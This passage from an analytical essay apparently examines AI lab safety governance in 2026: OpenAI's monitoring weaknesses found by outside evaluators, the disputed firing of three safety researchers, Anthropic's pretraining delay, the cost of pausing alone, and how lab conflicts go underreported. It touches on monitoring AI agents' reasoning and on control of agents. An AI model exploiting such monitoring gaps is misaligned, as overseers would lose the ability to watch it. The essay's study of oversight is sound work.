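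OpenAI restarted training about three weeks before announcing on 23 October that it had done so. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the weaknesses they had found in the company's monitoring during their summer review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

### Three dismissals

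On the day training resumed, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which investigated the attack independently.

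OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it remains committed to outside evaluators and agrees with the recommendations the three made in their letter.

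Each of the three describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only in conversation, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. His post appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
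- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and denies having done so.
- Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, it had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

The three also deny leaking worries about Astra's monitoring to the news site *The Information*, which published an article on the subject on 1 September.

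Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, as saying, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." Shaunna Thomas, who runs a political committee called Guardrails Alliance, said OpenAI was punishing insiders for their warnings. Both were outside critics responding to the *Journal*'s first report, a week before the three published their accounts, so their comments show how the dismissals looked but do not help establish what happened.

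If OpenAI's account is right, people given privileged access for safety work misused it, which is an agency problem among overseers. If the critics are right, the company removed employees who passed unwelcome information to outside overseers. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone who talks to evaluators every day has many chances to break a broad rule on sensitive information, and a company that finds them inconvenient has a reason to enforce the rule strictly.

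It is not publicly known who decided to dismiss them. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, but someone else may have made the decision. It is also unclear whether the safety committee knew beforehand. It should have known, because its part-time directors rely on employees like these to learn what is going wrong, and they cannot protect those employees if they first learn of a dismissal from a newspaper.

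The three former employees warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this fear, but OpenAI could cheaply survey its safety staff anonymously, much as Boeing surveyed the employees who checked its aircraft.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR, although thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the access much narrower than Altman had promised.

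### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had incidents of its own in 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The evaluations are a form of oversight because they show what a model can do, so halting them reduced one danger but also left the company knowing less about its models for a time.

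On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had raised the security and alignment standard it required before training its next generation of models, and did not yet meet it. It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay is "at least six weeks", and Amodei says no incident caused it.

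Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Moving respected leaders into safety work may reduce the career problem that separation creates, because it shows ambitious people that the work has status. These leaders also bring knowledge that would take an outsider months to learn. But if they expect to return to building models in a year, they have a reason not to make enemies on the teams that build them.

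Amodei writes that "we" decided on the delay, so it is not public whether the company's responsible scaling officer, its board or Amodei himself insisted on it. Since February, Anthropic's policy had required it to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its current leaders therefore probably chose the delay, rather than having it imposed by an officer enforcing a rule. The delay is good evidence that these leaders will accept some delay, but weak evidence about what would happen under other leaders or in a closer race.

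The delay also benefits Anthropic's shareholders. Amodei gives the security of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, as one of the two main reasons for it. A thief who copied the weights would harm strangers but also take the company's most valuable property. In the terms used earlier, the company would bear a large share *s* of the harm, so a board that cared only about profit might also have approved some delay.

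Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, and that it is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are hard to see from outside.

### The price of stopping alone

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. The actual loss may be smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models while it waits, and because rivals have paused too.

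OpenAI makes a similar complaint. In a post published a few hours after Amodei's, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had hurt the company's competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Press accounts of the post include no figure for this. OpenAI also said that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

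The worked example can include this cost. Let *C*₀ be what the company loses by wrongly stopping a safe release if its rivals stop as well, and let *g* be the further loss if they carry on. The reviewer in the example was worth having if an unsafe release cost more than 3.6 times as much as a wrongly stopped safe one. That threshold is now

3.6 × (*C*₀ + *g*).

If *g* equals *C*₀, an unsafe release has to be twice as harmful as before to justify the reviewer, even though neither she nor the model has changed.

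Much of *g* is a loss only to the company, because a customer who buys from a rival during the pause loses little and the rival gains the sale. A company that counts *g* in full will therefore pause less often than outsiders would want. The exception is when the rival is more careless, because the pause then does less good than it seems to by shifting business to a more dangerous supplier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already warned in September that commercial incentives could make the risks more acute. He and OpenAI both want common rules, which would reduce *g*. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a reason to stress how much their pauses cost, since this is their best argument for rules that also bind their competitors. Their claims are plausible, but nobody outside the companies has checked them.

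### The conflicts that nobody reports

Companies publicise their pauses much more readily than their refusals to pause. Suppose safety staff at a hypothetical company ask for a pause 20 times and executives agree 5 times. If the company announces all 5 pauses and only 1 of the 15 refusals leaks, outsiders will see safety staff prevail in 5 of 6 conflicts, when they actually prevailed in 5 of 20.

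The record also leaves out conflicts that never started. Safety researchers may not object when they expect to lose, and they may object less often after seeing colleagues leave. If a company's executives never overrule anyone, that could be because the company has an excellent safety culture or because its safety staff are afraid to object.

Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale in October, but not why or who decided against it. A board committee could provide some of this information without revealing trade secrets by publishing, a year later, how often safety staff had asked for a delay, how often executives had agreed, and how often the committee had stepped in.
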